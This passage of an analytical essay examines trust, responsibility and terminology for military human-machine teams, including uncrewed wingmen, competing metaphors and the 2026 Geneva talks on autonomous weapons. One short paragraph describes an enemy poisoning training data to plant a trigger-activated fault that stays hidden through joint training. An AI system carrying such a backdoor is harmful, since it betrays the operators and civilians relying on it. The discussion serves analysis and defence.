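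He wants to replace gut feeling with simulator-generated "heatmaps" of how reliable an agent is at each task, and a manual that applies to every aircraft using the same software. Judgments of how hard a task is should also account for the operator's attention. A pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to give her wingman only one instruction every five minutes, so a task that needs more frequent instructions is hard, however well the agent performs it in a simulator.

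The invented recognition system shows why surprises need this treatment. Suppose the same success rates apply to a wingman's manoeuvres, and that the pilot finds 10% of its correct moves surprising and 90% of its wrong ones. In normal conditions, correct surprises make up 9.5% of all moves (0.95 × 0.10) and wrong surprises 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). About two-thirds of the surprises are therefore correct, so the pilot should be patient with them. If she overrides them all, she blocks about two correct moves for every wrong one. Under jamming, correct surprises make up 7% of moves and wrong ones 27%, so about four-fifths of the surprises are mistakes and she should act quickly.

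This is calibrated trust applied to a cockpit, and it answers part of Roff and Danks's worry by basing trust on measured tendencies instead of a comrade's character. Search acknowledges that live sensor data may differ from training data, and that an agent with "ten thousand years of perfect training data" can still fail because of a bug in the latest update. He also wants operators to judge surprises on their merits, but a pilot who has time for one instruction every five minutes can't do much judging in flight and has to do nearly all of it beforehand.

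Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, who has overseen the Air Force's battle-network programmes, has argued for keeping AI closer to what people can check. On a panel recorded in AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, he said he wanted "high trust human machine teams". But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he has also said that narrow uses of AI let operators second-guess it, because they still have a good sense of what the results should look like.

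Cropsey's safeguard works only while human intuition is a good test of the machine, and Search argues that it often won't be. Both can be right about different jobs. When a mistake could cause a mid-air collision, it is worth losing some ingenuity to keep the machine's task narrow and its results predictable. An aircraft sent ahead to confuse enemy radar can have more freedom, because its unexpected behavior would mostly affect the enemy.

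Makers of counter-drone weapons want operators to trust machines because attacks leave no time to do otherwise. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the defence firm Epirus, told an Air Force conference in September that trust is crucial when an operator has only seconds. The operator has to know that a directed-energy weapon will stop the drones, cause little other damage and save scarce interceptors. Hiatt called the basis for such trust "physics fact". He expects people to start "in the loop" and eventually to start the process and stay outside it.

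We can establish from physics that a beam will disable a drone, but not that the software has picked the right drone. The Patriot's missile also worked as designed when the system picked the wrong target. Hiatt's company has a commercial interest in whether operators trust these systems. Still, he is right that an operator who stops to reconsider every shot against a large attack will probably lose, so most of her reasons for trusting the system have to come from earlier testing.

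The participants agreed more about how to get that evidence. Kendall told the July event that simulations and exercises would be key to trust between operators and uncrewed wingmen (Stassis 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). In an August report for the Atlantic Council, *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) treated building trust as a separate challenge from acquiring the technology, and expected most future operations to take place with poor connections or none. Under those conditions, an operator who trusts a wingman mainly because she can always call it back would lose that reason to trust it.

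The Army's cyber command extends trust to its AI agents in steps. The agents check in with human teams daily, and people correct their work, retrain them if necessary and decide which tasks they might do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). In October the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that a person was still in the loop for all of this work. This is a sensible way to calibrate trust, as long as the command remembers that an agent's record from before retraining is only partial evidence of how it will perform afterward. An air force using the same method with wingmen would need much longer to gather as much evidence, because networks produce far more cases in a week.

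### Whether a machine can trust a soldier

Human teammates trust each other, so a team that included a machine might also need the machine to trust the humans. Machines already do something like this when they limit their reliance on people. A weapon that requires a code before it accepts an order does not rely solely on the person giving the order. The software that pulls a fighter away from the ground in effect stops relying on the pilot when he seems about to crash.

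Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021) proposed a more general version, which they call artificial trust. The machine compares a task's requirements with its estimate of a person's capabilities to help decide who should do the task. A wingman could use this estimate to send fewer questions to a busy pilot, or to ask her to repeat an order that makes no sense. Asking her to repeat the order could save her life if she is short of oxygen, because she may not realise that her judgement is failing.

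In the invented example, the recognition system is right in 95% of normal cases and the operator in 85%. By the same calculation, a system that trusted her only as far as her record justified would overrule her whenever they disagreed in normal conditions. Armed forces generally won't allow that for decisions to kill, for reasons that a success rate doesn't measure, such as keeping a person answerable for the decision. They let the ground-collision system overrule the pilot because the pilot almost certainly doesn't want to hit the ground.

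Artificial trust is an estimate of performance, so it meets the criterion only in the functional sense. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and a machine with nothing to lose isn't vulnerable in the way a pilot is. On Baier's account, the soldier would also have to be able to betray the machine. A pilot can betray a human wingman by flying home without telling him that the attack is off, but she can't betray an uncrewed wingman that way because she owes it no explanation.

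## Dogs, centaurs and assistants as alternative models

Soldiers already trust some partners that can't explain themselves or answer for their mistakes. When a dog trained to smell explosives leads a patrol down a track, the soldiers behind it step where it has stepped. The dog is more than a tool, because it can ignore a command, but no army would hold it responsible for missing a bomb. Several writers think a comparison like this describes autonomous systems better than "tool" or "teammate" does, though they disagree about which comparison to use.

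### The dog and its handler

Wood, who argued that no single scale can measure trustworthiness, wants armed forces to call soldiers who work with opaque AI systems "handlers" instead of "users". A system is opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow what happens in between. Dogs are opaque too, but a good handler can usually tell when her dog is likely to misbehave.

She learns this by spending time with the dog. Wood points out that owners often trust a pet more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. He thinks trust in an opaque system should likewise rest on familiarity rather than transparency. He admits that familiarity doesn't automatically make an owner good at predicting her dog's behavior, and that she also needs some technical knowledge.

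A handler needs to know how the dog was trained as well as what it can do. Two Labradors may both fetch on command, but one trained for hunting will run straight at the object, while a guide dog will look after its blind owner first. Wood therefore wants handlers to take part in a system's training. They would learn what data it trains on, watch it make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order a handler to use the system for a task, but the handler would decide whether it was safe and lawful to "take off the leash", and would answer for the result. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find out what went wrong and have some say in any retraining.

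The dog model allows for trust and a modest kind of shared goal, since dog and handler both work to find the bomb, even if the dog only wants its ball. When a machine takes the dog's place, commitment in the normative sense is one-sided, because only the handler has duties.

The joint training is the best part of the model. Major Search watched an AI agent make an inappropriate turn during a very simple flight, and learned something about it that he probably wouldn't have found in a specification. But a handler's "feel" for a system has limits. Suppose a wingman's software has a fault that appears on average once in 500 flights. A handler who flies 100 training missions with it has about an 18% chance of seeing the fault (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). In a fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying once a day, the fault would appear about once a day. Handlers who try to break the system will find more faults than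 this, but a handler could still learn things from a shared record of every flight that she might never learn from her own aircraft.

#### Where the comparison with dogs fails

Wood concedes several differences between dogs and machines, the most serious being that machines can share software over a network. If one wingman's software mistakes a water truck for a missile launcher, every aircraft with the same software may do the same, whereas a dog that panics and bites a villager doesn't affect the other dogs. He concludes that handlers must control such systems more closely than dogs. That probably isn't enough, because each handler sees only her own aircraft. Whoever notices the fault first also needs the authority to ground the fleet, or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

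Dogs and AI systems also make mistakes for different reasons. A dog goes wrong through fear or frenzy, and its ears and posture may warn the handler beforehand. An AI system goes wrong because of a programming error, bad training data or enemy jamming, and it may give no outward sign. Designers would have to build in a warning, such as an alert that the current scene is very unlike anything in the training data.

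Wood also mentions poisoned data, meaning training data that an enemy has corrupted. This is a particular problem for a model based on familiarity, because an enemy could plant a fault that appears only in response to a certain signal. The system would then work properly through months of joint training, and its handler would trust it more as a result.

Some soldiers have grown fond of their robots. A handler has to know her system well without becoming so attached that she won't risk losing it. Wood suggests pairing her with a program that is loaded into a vehicle or aircraft shortly before deployment, so that the program survives a crash. This would suit wingmen, since the US Air Force already buys their software separately from their airframes. But the handler would then become attached to the software instead, and might hesitate to report a fault that could lead to its withdrawal. Wood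 doesn't claim to have a final solution and expects armed forces to keep struggling with this balance.

#### Seeing a machine as a collaborator

Wood holds that machines only execute processes and don't act in the philosophical or legal sense. He wants handlers to understand that AI systems are not agents, "at least, not yet", but also to view these systems as agents they work with, because he thinks treating an opaque system like a hammer is risky and perhaps negligent. He is therefore asking handlers to adopt a view that he thinks is literally false.

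People sometimes have good reasons to act as if something were true when they know it isn't. Soldiers learn to treat every rifle as loaded, even one they have just emptied, because the pretence keeps them careful. A handler could similarly act as if her system had a will of its own, so that she never stopped watching for surprises.

But pretending that a rifle is loaded only makes a soldier more careful, whereas seeing a machine as a collaborator could make a handler less careful. A collaborator may do something unexpected, but is also supposed to be on our side, and we tend to let collaborators work unsupervised. Wood needs handlers to be vigilant without being reassured in this way. Handlers could also see the machine as something other than a collaborator or a hammer. Bomb-disposal technicians, for example, don't need to see old explosives as collaborators to be extremely wary of them,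 because they know the explosives can go off unpredictably.

A handler who sees the machine as an agent might also be quicker to say that the machine did it. This needn't weaken responsibility, since a man whose dog has bitten a child can say that the dog did it and still accept that he must answer for it. So Wood's position is workable, but it makes the machine a teammate only in the perceived sense, because handlers are told to see it as one. An army could adopt the joint training and the clear responsibility without telling anyone to see the machine as a collaborator.

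### The child soldier

Some writers, including the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, have compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier makes his own choices, but we can't hold him fully responsible for them.

Wood rejects the comparison with child soldiers for two reasons. Their use raises so many moral and legal problems of its own that it taints the discussion. Children in the terror of war are also far less predictable than a lawful weapon, because soldiers must be able to control such a weapon's effects.

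Unpredictability is the better reason, since an unpleasant comparison can still be accurate. The child soldier comparison also draws attention to the responsibility of those who deploy the system, which the dog comparison obscures. When a child soldier kills someone, we blame the people who recruited and armed him at least as much as the corporal beside him. Similarly, an air force that fields an unready system may be more to blame than the system's handler. But sending a child to war also wrongs the child, and a machine with no interests can't be wronged. The comparison is nearly useless as a guide to teamwork, because it includes independent behaviour but not commitment or any grounds for trust.

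### The centaur

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, used the centaur, half man and half horse, as an image for teams in which people direct machines and each contributes what it does best. Machines are fast and precise, while people cope better with the unexpected. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work put human-machine teaming at the centre of the Pentagon's strategy as early as 2015. CNAS (2015), the think tank where Scharre works, supported the idea by citing chess, where teams of people and computers were then said to beat either playing alone, and predicted that such teams would also be the best in combat.

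Scharre's military example is C-RAM, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. It can find and destroy targets without help, but American doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

The centaur model accounts for shared goals in the simplest possible way, by treating human and machine as one creature with one head. But a creature can't commit to its own legs or show solidarity with them. Wood objects that we don't trust an extension of ourselves in the way we trust a separate partner. He also thinks the image hides how much an autonomous system does without real-time human control.

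Chess has since become an argument against the centaur model. In the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), a recorded debate with Sparrow, Scharre said that chess programs had become so good that a human partner gets in the way. He described Garry Kasparov's newer "shepherd" model, in which a person chooses the right AI for a job instead of playing alongside it.

War is much messier than chess, so people may remain useful in it for longer. Scharre also suggested in the debate that there may be decisions machines should not make even if they could make them well. This is a better argument for the centaur, but it gives a different reason for putting a human in charge, which is that someone should exercise judgement and be responsible, whether or not the pair wins more often.

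### The minotaur

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Adam Henschke (2023) expect that in many military teams AI will direct the humans, rather than the reverse. They call these teams minotaurs, after the creature with a bull's head and a man's body. They argue that AI has advanced faster than robotics, so it is often easier to replace people who plan than people who do physical work. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides where to store each product, and workers couldn't find anything without its instructions. An artillery crew could similarly haul and load guns while software chooses the targets.

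This can happen without anyone putting the machine in command. Suppose a soldier's headset marks a figure in a doorway as a threat. The software has combined video from three drones, and the soldier has seen only a shadow. If he overrules it and is wrong, his friends may die. After the software has been right fifty times, he will treat its advice much like an order.

Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM, Scharre's example of a centaur, is really a minotaur, because the person who authorises the shot is unlikely to contradict the machine. An army could test this by adding false targets to an exercise and counting how many the operators reject. A high rate of agreement alone wouldn't show that operators defer to the machine, since a competent operator should usually agree with a machine that is usually right.

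Autonomy is most valuable when decisions are fast and communications are down. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), these are also the conditions in which current models' fragility is most dangerous, operators are most inclined to defer to the machine, and no person can stop a mistake. This is a problem for the handler as well as the centaur, since a handler who can't reach her system can't act on her feeling that something is wrong.

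#### Whether a machine may send people to die

Sparrow and Henschke think the minotaur may be ethically attractive, because faster decisions could prevent friendly fire and save soldiers' lives. They also consider two objections. A Kantian would say that people must never be treated merely as means, and that a machine can't show them the respect this requires. A republican, meaning someone who sees freedom as not being at another's mercy, would say that a machine's power over people is always arbitrary, because machines can't take part in giving and answering reasons.

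Sparrow and Henschke reply that human officers also use soldiers for larger purposes and sometimes give orders they couldn't justify in terms of the soldiers' own interests. This is true, but a soldier who survives a reckless order can confront the officer who gave it, and the officer may have to live with the answer they give. Sparrow and Henschke themselves still feel that something is wrong with letting machines send people to their deaths. They expect the law to assign responsibility to a human further up the chain of command.

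Whether a team is a minotaur also depends on where one draws its boundary. A squad led by an AI would be a minotaur, but a human captain could still command the AI. The soldiers could keep their solidarity and their commitments to each other, so they would still be a team in the full sense. The machine would pursue the shared goal in the functional sense, and the soldiers' trust in it would probably be close to obedience.

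Some officers accept part of this view. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* defends keeping people in charge at the strategic level, where an AI general would raise moral questions that data can't settle. But it expects a natural drift towards minotaurs at the tactical level and says this may be appropriate. That is a strange level at which to relax human control, since infantry squads do much of the killing and dying.

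### The sidekick

In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) suggest a humbler model, the sidekick. They design software for high-pressure work such as defence, and found the argument between "tool" and "teammate" unproductive in practice. A sidekick, such as Batman's Robin, does some jobs himself and makes the hero's jobs easier. They want their software to anticipate what a user needs, fit into the way she already works, stay within its limits and keep out of her way.

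Three prototypes for the US military are designed to help people with specific tasks. ALFRED searches hundreds of thousands of documents for Army intelligence analysts and puts the most useful ones first. MAVERICK helps missile-defence analysts find patterns in huge quantities of simulation data. CHEWBACCA uses augmented-reality glasses to give inexperienced Navy aircraft mechanics step-by-step instructions, so they can work like experts.

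The sidekick model includes mutual adjustment, some trust, and help in the functional sense. It excludes joint commitment, because the hero sets the goal and can switch the sidekick off. It also excludes solidarity, although Chewbacca repeatedly risks his life for Han Solo and audiences love him largely for that. "Sidekick" may therefore raise some of the same false expectations as "teammate".

The Navy's CHEWBACCA shows that a friendly name can reveal little about who is in charge. A junior mechanic who follows every instruction from her glasses, because she doesn't yet know enough to disagree, is quite close to being the body of a minotaur, with the machine as its head. Bruni and colleagues report no trials showing that their users worked better, and they had not yet compared their approach with rival ones. "Sidekick" is also a trademark of Aptima, the company where two of the three researchers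 worked. Their principles are sensible design advice, but there is no evidence yet that the sidekick metaphor improves on the alternatives.

### Powerful tools under human control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks designers should give up on artificial teammates and build better tools. Engineers have often placed systems on a single scale from full human control to full computer autonomy, which Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. The scale implies that people lose control as machines do more. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) treats human control and computer autonomy as separate and aims for high levels of both. For example, a digital camera can set the focus and exposure while the photographer previews the picture and decides when to take it.

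Shneiderman calls such devices "supertools", and uses "tele-bots" for machines that people control at a distance. He worries that the word "teammate" leads designers to imitate people instead of exploiting what computers do better. *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, published by Strategic Finance, adds three dangers that the information scientist Lionel Robert sees in treating humanlike robots as peers: people get attached to them, expect them to take responsibility, and misjudge what they are for. In a book excerpt printed in *Hitting the Books*, Shneiderman says that computers are not legally or morally responsible participants.

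He deliberately drops shared goals, commitment and solidarity, and keeps only the kind of trust we have in a reliable machine. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) reports a common criticism that he confuses being a teammate *of* humans with being a *humanlike* teammate. An uncrewed wingman could work closely with its pilot on a problem neither could solve alone, without a face, a name or any small talk. The criticism answers his worry about imitation well, but it doesn't affect his argument about responsibility.

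An operator's control is harder to guarantee in war than with a camera. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes tele-bots as giving their operators continuous, detailed feedback. An enemy can cut off that feedback by jamming. But Shneiderman's examples of tele-bots include NASA's Mars rovers, which nobody can steer moment by moment because radio signals take minutes to reach Mars. A wingman could be a tele-bot in this looser sense, although a rover's controllers can usually take hours to plan and the rover isn't under attack.

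### One wingman under six models

Suppose an uncrewed wingman flies ahead of its pilot's aircraft to look for a missile launcher. The wingman's software finds a match beside a row of parked trucks and requests permission to fire, which the pilot has ten seconds to grant or refuse.

If she has trained as a handler, she may remember that the software used to confuse launchers with cranes on wet ground, and hold fire. As the head of a centaur, she would combine the wingman's images with her own knowledge, perhaps that refugees were on that road an hour ago. A good sidekick would have found yesterday's picture of the site and silenced the less urgent alarms. A good supertool would show her the evidence for the match and let her abort the missile after launch. In a minotaur, she sees "97% match" and presses the button. If the wingman were like a child soldier, she shouldn't have brought it.

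The table applies each model to three questions about this aircraft. Some of the answers are inferences, because not all of the models' proponents were writing about wingmen.

| Model | Who decides? | Who answers for errors? | What may the pilot feel towards the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and handler | The pilot decides when to release it, and the software then makes many choices itself | The pilot, as its handler | Trust built on familiarity, but not enough attachment to protect it |
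| Child soldier | The machine, often unpredictably | Mainly the people who sent it | Wariness |
| Centaur | The pilot | The pilot and her commanders | Confidence, as in an extension of herself |
| Minotaur | The software in practice, even if she presses the button | Someone further up the chain of command | Deference, and perhaps resentment |
| Sidekick | The pilot, while the software does routine jobs unasked | Probably the pilot | Trust, and relief at having less to do |
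| Supertool or tele-bot | The pilot | The people who build and use it | Confidence in her own control, with no sense of partnership |

Most of these models could apply to the same aircraft. An air force could give the pilot a handler's training, a supertool's display and a sidekick's help with routine work, and still create a minotaur if she never has time to say no. Sparrow and Henschke count the Ghost Bat among the systems that suppliers present as centaurs. Their argument that robots have clumsy bodies is weaker for aircraft, which move easily, but the argument from speed is stronger.

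The handler model is the most useful of the six when jamming is likely, because the handler does much of her work before take-off. She decides whether the software is fit for the particular mission, given the weather and the people nearby. The tele-bot model is less useful once the link is lost.

A dog handler normally works with one dog, while a pilot may have to direct several autonomous wingmen during a battle. In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) propose that teams of human operators, helped by AI "proxy operators", manage autonomous weapons together. This would spread the work but make it less clear who controlled the weapons. Shared software could also make the pilot's job easier. If all her wingmen run the same program, she has only one program to get to know, although a fault in it could affect them all.

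## What changes when doctrine says "team", "interaction" or "use"

A pilot's manual, the rules of engagement, the contract for the aircraft and the report of any inquiry after something goes wrong often use different words for the same work with the same machine. These words will be plainer than "centaur", a term an air force is unlikely to use for a pilot and machine together.

### Which words armed forces use

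People who develop and sell military machines like the word "teaming". Boeing developed the Ghost Bat as the "Airpower Teaming System", and the British concept note of 2018 uses the word in its title. The US Army, though, chose "integration" for its planned units of humans and machines. Judson (2023) reported in *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* that General James Rainey, who led Army Futures Command, was assembling a group in 2023 to work on "human-machine integration".

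Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who ran the Army's office for rapid capabilities, distinguished human-machine integration from human-machine teaming. The Army had already done teaming, for example with drones that scouted or struck targets for soldiers. Integration would combine soldiers and robots in whole formations, because an army fights in formations. The Army asked its Combined Arms Center to work out how these integrated formations would fit into doctrine, supply and training.

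The word "integration" does not imply loyalty between the things being integrated, such as a radio and a tank. But it can make soldiers sound like components too. Although Rainey said the Army would never hand ethical decisions in combat to a robot, he also called the soldier "our most precious weapon system". His deputy, Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, wondered whether robots were more like working dogs.

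The Army's researchers haven't settled on one word either. RAND's 2025 study has "team" in its title and "integration" in its subtitle. Madison and colleagues use "partnerships", "effective teaming" and "meaningful human control" in a single abstract.

Policies about responsibility use more guarded language. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In its 2022 policy on military AI, Britain promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. NATO asked for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves in its 2021 AI strategy. In these examples, at least, "team" describes what a machine can contribute and the more guarded terms appear when somebody has to be in charge, although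 a pilot has to follow both kinds of document on the same flight.

### "Use" and "control" in Geneva

States have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on a shared draft. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), doesn't contain the word "team". It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in, and treats them throughout as things that people develop, use and deactivate.

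The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and be able to deactivate it in time. The law places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

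People establish this kind of control mostly beforehand. A pilot who loses contact with her wingman still has some control if she chose a small area and a short period for its mission. According to a United Nations transcript of the experts' last session, Turkey said for the record that it didn't take the word to require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. That reading is reasonable, but it allows a state to claim control of a weapon that nobody is watching.

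Other governments also endorsed human control but disagreed about what it required. At a meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Russia also called human control important, but wanted each state to decide its form. The United States sought flexibility on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, had noted in March that the experts agreed on the importance of human judgement and control but struggled to agree on wording.

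The wording matters because lawyers will use it to trace who was responsible. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation argued for keeping "human control" in the text because it feared that removing the phrase would make it harder to say who should answer for a war crime. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, added that the chain of command must always be human. That would exclude any machine from it, even one that soldiers had come to treat as their squad leader.

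"Interaction" plays a smaller part in the talks. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* records a chair's view that people can exercise responsibility at different points in a weapon's life and "through human-machine interaction". Governments that disagree about control can all accept the phrase, since pressing a button and supervising a month of testing are both interactions. The term becomes more definite in procurement. The notice for a March 2026 event on buying military AI, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the stage when officials specify the requirements for human-machine interaction. Engineers need specific requirements to build to, such as that a warning must appear within two seconds.

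#### What states agreed in 2026

The experts adopted their final report in early September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But some states, including Russia and the United States, had insisted on changes that weakened the text, and it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

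These cuts leave the word "control" in place but make it harder to test whether a state has it. An officer can check whether a weapon behaved predictably in trials, and an inquiry can check whether anyone can trace why it fired. If a state doesn't have to show either, it can claim control much more easily.

The chair explained the definition more strictly, saying that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A wingman that can attack by itself would therefore apparently fall under the definition, even if its air force called it a teammate and normally required it to get permission first.

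The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. States agreed to spend two more years trying to "elaborate" a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts may also recommend whether the accord should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

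The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, regretted this outcome. In August it had set out a stronger position in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It called the requirement for human judgement and control essential, and also the requirements for predictability and reliability that states would drop from the text a few weeks later. It wanted two further rules:

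- a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people
- a restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars

The second rule is meant for objects whose status, unlike a tank's, can change. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but the bus may be back on its school route by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. The ICRC's proposals would therefore limit what people may use a machine to do, whether soldiers thought of it as a comrade or as equipment.

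### Objections to "team"

In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) make the broadest objection. They argue that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, meaning that both are capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility, or at least behave as if they were. A machine may have a lot of freedom in how it reaches its ends, but a person always chooses those ends. They call this "heteronomy", or being governed by somebody else.

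The idea that teammates have similar status is difficult to apply to military teams, because a general and a private are far from equal. They are still equal in one way that matters here. A court can try either of them for murder, but it cannot try a machine wingman. The argument is weaker where it relies on machines not choosing their own goals, because states choose most of a conscript's goals too.

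Evans and colleagues also point out that whoever chooses the machine's goals may have different interests from the person working beside it. They write about workplaces, where the employer owns the AI "co-worker", but the point applies to squadrons too. After a near miss, a human wingman can tell an inquiry that the air force rushed the training, but the machine's log contains only what its maker and owner decided to record. A pilot who thinks of the machine as a colleague may expect it to support her, but it can't take sides.

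#### Commanders and subordinates

Calling a machine a team member can also suggest that it has a superior, and "superior" has a specific meaning in criminal law. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under her control. The prosecutor has to show that she knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them, stop them or have the culprits investigated.

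Alessandra Spadaro's *A Weapon Is No Subordinate* (2023) argues that the doctrine of command responsibility doesn't fit autonomous weapons, because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime. An autonomous wingman that hits an ambulance hasn't committed a crime, because it can't have a guilty mind. Its commander also can't hand it over for trial. She is responsible for her own decision to attack with it, as she would be with artillery.

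Treating the machine as a subordinate might convict some careless commanders who would otherwise go free. Under command responsibility, "should have known" is a fairly low standard, and it could catch a commander who never read the test reports on her wingmen. When the court tries someone for an attack of her own, it generally requires intent and knowledge, which are harder to prove. But states can punish carelessness directly under their own military law, and that seems better than having a court pretend that an aircraft committed a war crime. Command responsibility also still applies to the people under her command, including an operator who deliberately sends a wingman to attack civilians.

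In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2023), Brendan Walker-Munro and Zena Assaad examine mixed responsibility. They ask what happens to blame and liability when a machine does wrong while a person is linked to it or overseeing it. They consider civil claims as well as crimes, and they include unarmed machines.

Calling a machine a teammate affects blame more than liability. If an uncrewed supply truck knocks down a farmer's wall, the state can owe him a new wall even if nobody was at fault, whatever the army calls the truck. When a human team fails, its members can share the blame, but a machine can't bear a share. The machine's share may disappear, or it may fall on whoever was closest. An operator who had only ten seconds and one small screen to work with could easily be blamed in this way. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of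 a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

#### Too many systems under one name

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) criticises a different word, but its reasoning transfers well. Nathan Wood, who also proposed the handler model, and his co-authors argue that "AI" covers so many military systems that people talk past each other. For example, an objection to software that chooses targets may not apply to software that schedules repairs. They note that even an influential textbook definition, which describes AI as building agents that do the right thing, arguably includes a toaster.

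They want writers to name the system, its task and its place in the decision. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, combines data from satellites, radars and social media posts, so it can advise an analyst on where to look. A planning agent recommends a course of action, and a wingman carries one out. "Human-machine teaming" covers all three, though people have much more time to notice an error in MetaConstellation's advice than one in a wingman's actions.

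Wood and colleagues accept that a law may need an umbrella term to set its scope. An air force can likewise use "teaming" as the name of a budget line. But the word is too broad for a particular aircraft's manual, because the pilot needs to know exactly what that aircraft will do without asking her.

### What "use" leaves out

Defenders of "team" can reply that "use" misleads too. Someone who uses a hammer decides where each blow lands. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where. A commander who says her squadron "used" such a weapon on a convoy can give the impression that a person chose the convoy.

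The word "use" doesn't always lead people to overestimate their control. Armies use landmines, and few people would assume that the soldier who buried one knows who will step on it. But an uncrewed wingman takes orders, sends back pictures and returns to base, so the pilot directing it could easily believe she has more control than she does. The word "team" may be a better warning, because most people have worked with a colleague who did something unexpected.

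The word "team" also directs designers' attention to the person. Madison and colleagues explain that meaningful human control rests on the ideas that a machine shouldn't apply force without any human control, and that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, isn't enough control. They also describe how Army commanders control human units today, through briefings, rehearsals, staff exercises and reports. These methods don't give commanders absolute control, and they can fail badly. During the battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, an American A-10 aircraft mistakenly attacked a unit of US Marines after communication had broken down.

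The best argument for the word "team" is that, on this account, a commander controls a unit largely by doing what good teams do. Teaming and control can therefore be compatible, and an army that buys a wingman as mere equipment may forget to rehearse with it.

It doesn't show that the word "team" is necessary, though. Pilots already train for months to use an ordinary aircraft. The Geneva draft, which refers to "use" throughout, calls for understandable interfaces, training, tests in realistic conditions and measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. A programme could fund all of these without describing people and machines as a team.

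"Team" adds one requirement that the draft lacks, which is that the machine must keep track of the person. An understandable interface only helps the person follow the machine. A wingman designed for a team should detect that its pilot hasn't answered for a minute and hold back an unimportant question. Designers who think only about use may leave this out. "Interaction" could include it, since interaction goes both ways, but the word is broad enough to cover a customer using a cash machine.

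### Whether the label changes what people do

Both sides assume that words influence soldiers. Critics fear that the word "team" will make soldiers trust machines too much, while supporters hope it will improve communication. Experiments give this assumption some support, but the effects are smaller and less consistent than either side tends to suggest.

*Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (Yan, 2026) reports six studies with 1,128 Chinese participants. In each study, participants saw an AI with either weaker or stronger humanlike cues and were then asked how willing they would be to work with it. In the study closest to the military debate, half of the 180 participants read about an "intelligent collaboration partner" named Archie, and half read about an "instrumental collaboration tool" labelled HAP.

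On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness averaged 4.37 for Archie and 3.92 for HAP, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). A randomly chosen participant who had read about Archie would be more willing than one who had read about HAP about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the description made no difference. Participants also rated Archie as warmer than HAP but no more competent.

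A similar study with 278 participants found no such effect. The AI was meant to help evaluate employees' performance. One version had a human name, spoke in the first person and was described as a human resources assistant, while the other was described as an algorithm. Participants again found the humanlike version warmer, but their willingness was practically the same, at 4.09 and 4.16. Perhaps people don't particularly want an AI that evaluates them to be friendly. Given the sampling error, the two studies could reflect the same effect, but only a very small one, between 0.1 and 0.2 points on the seven-point scale.

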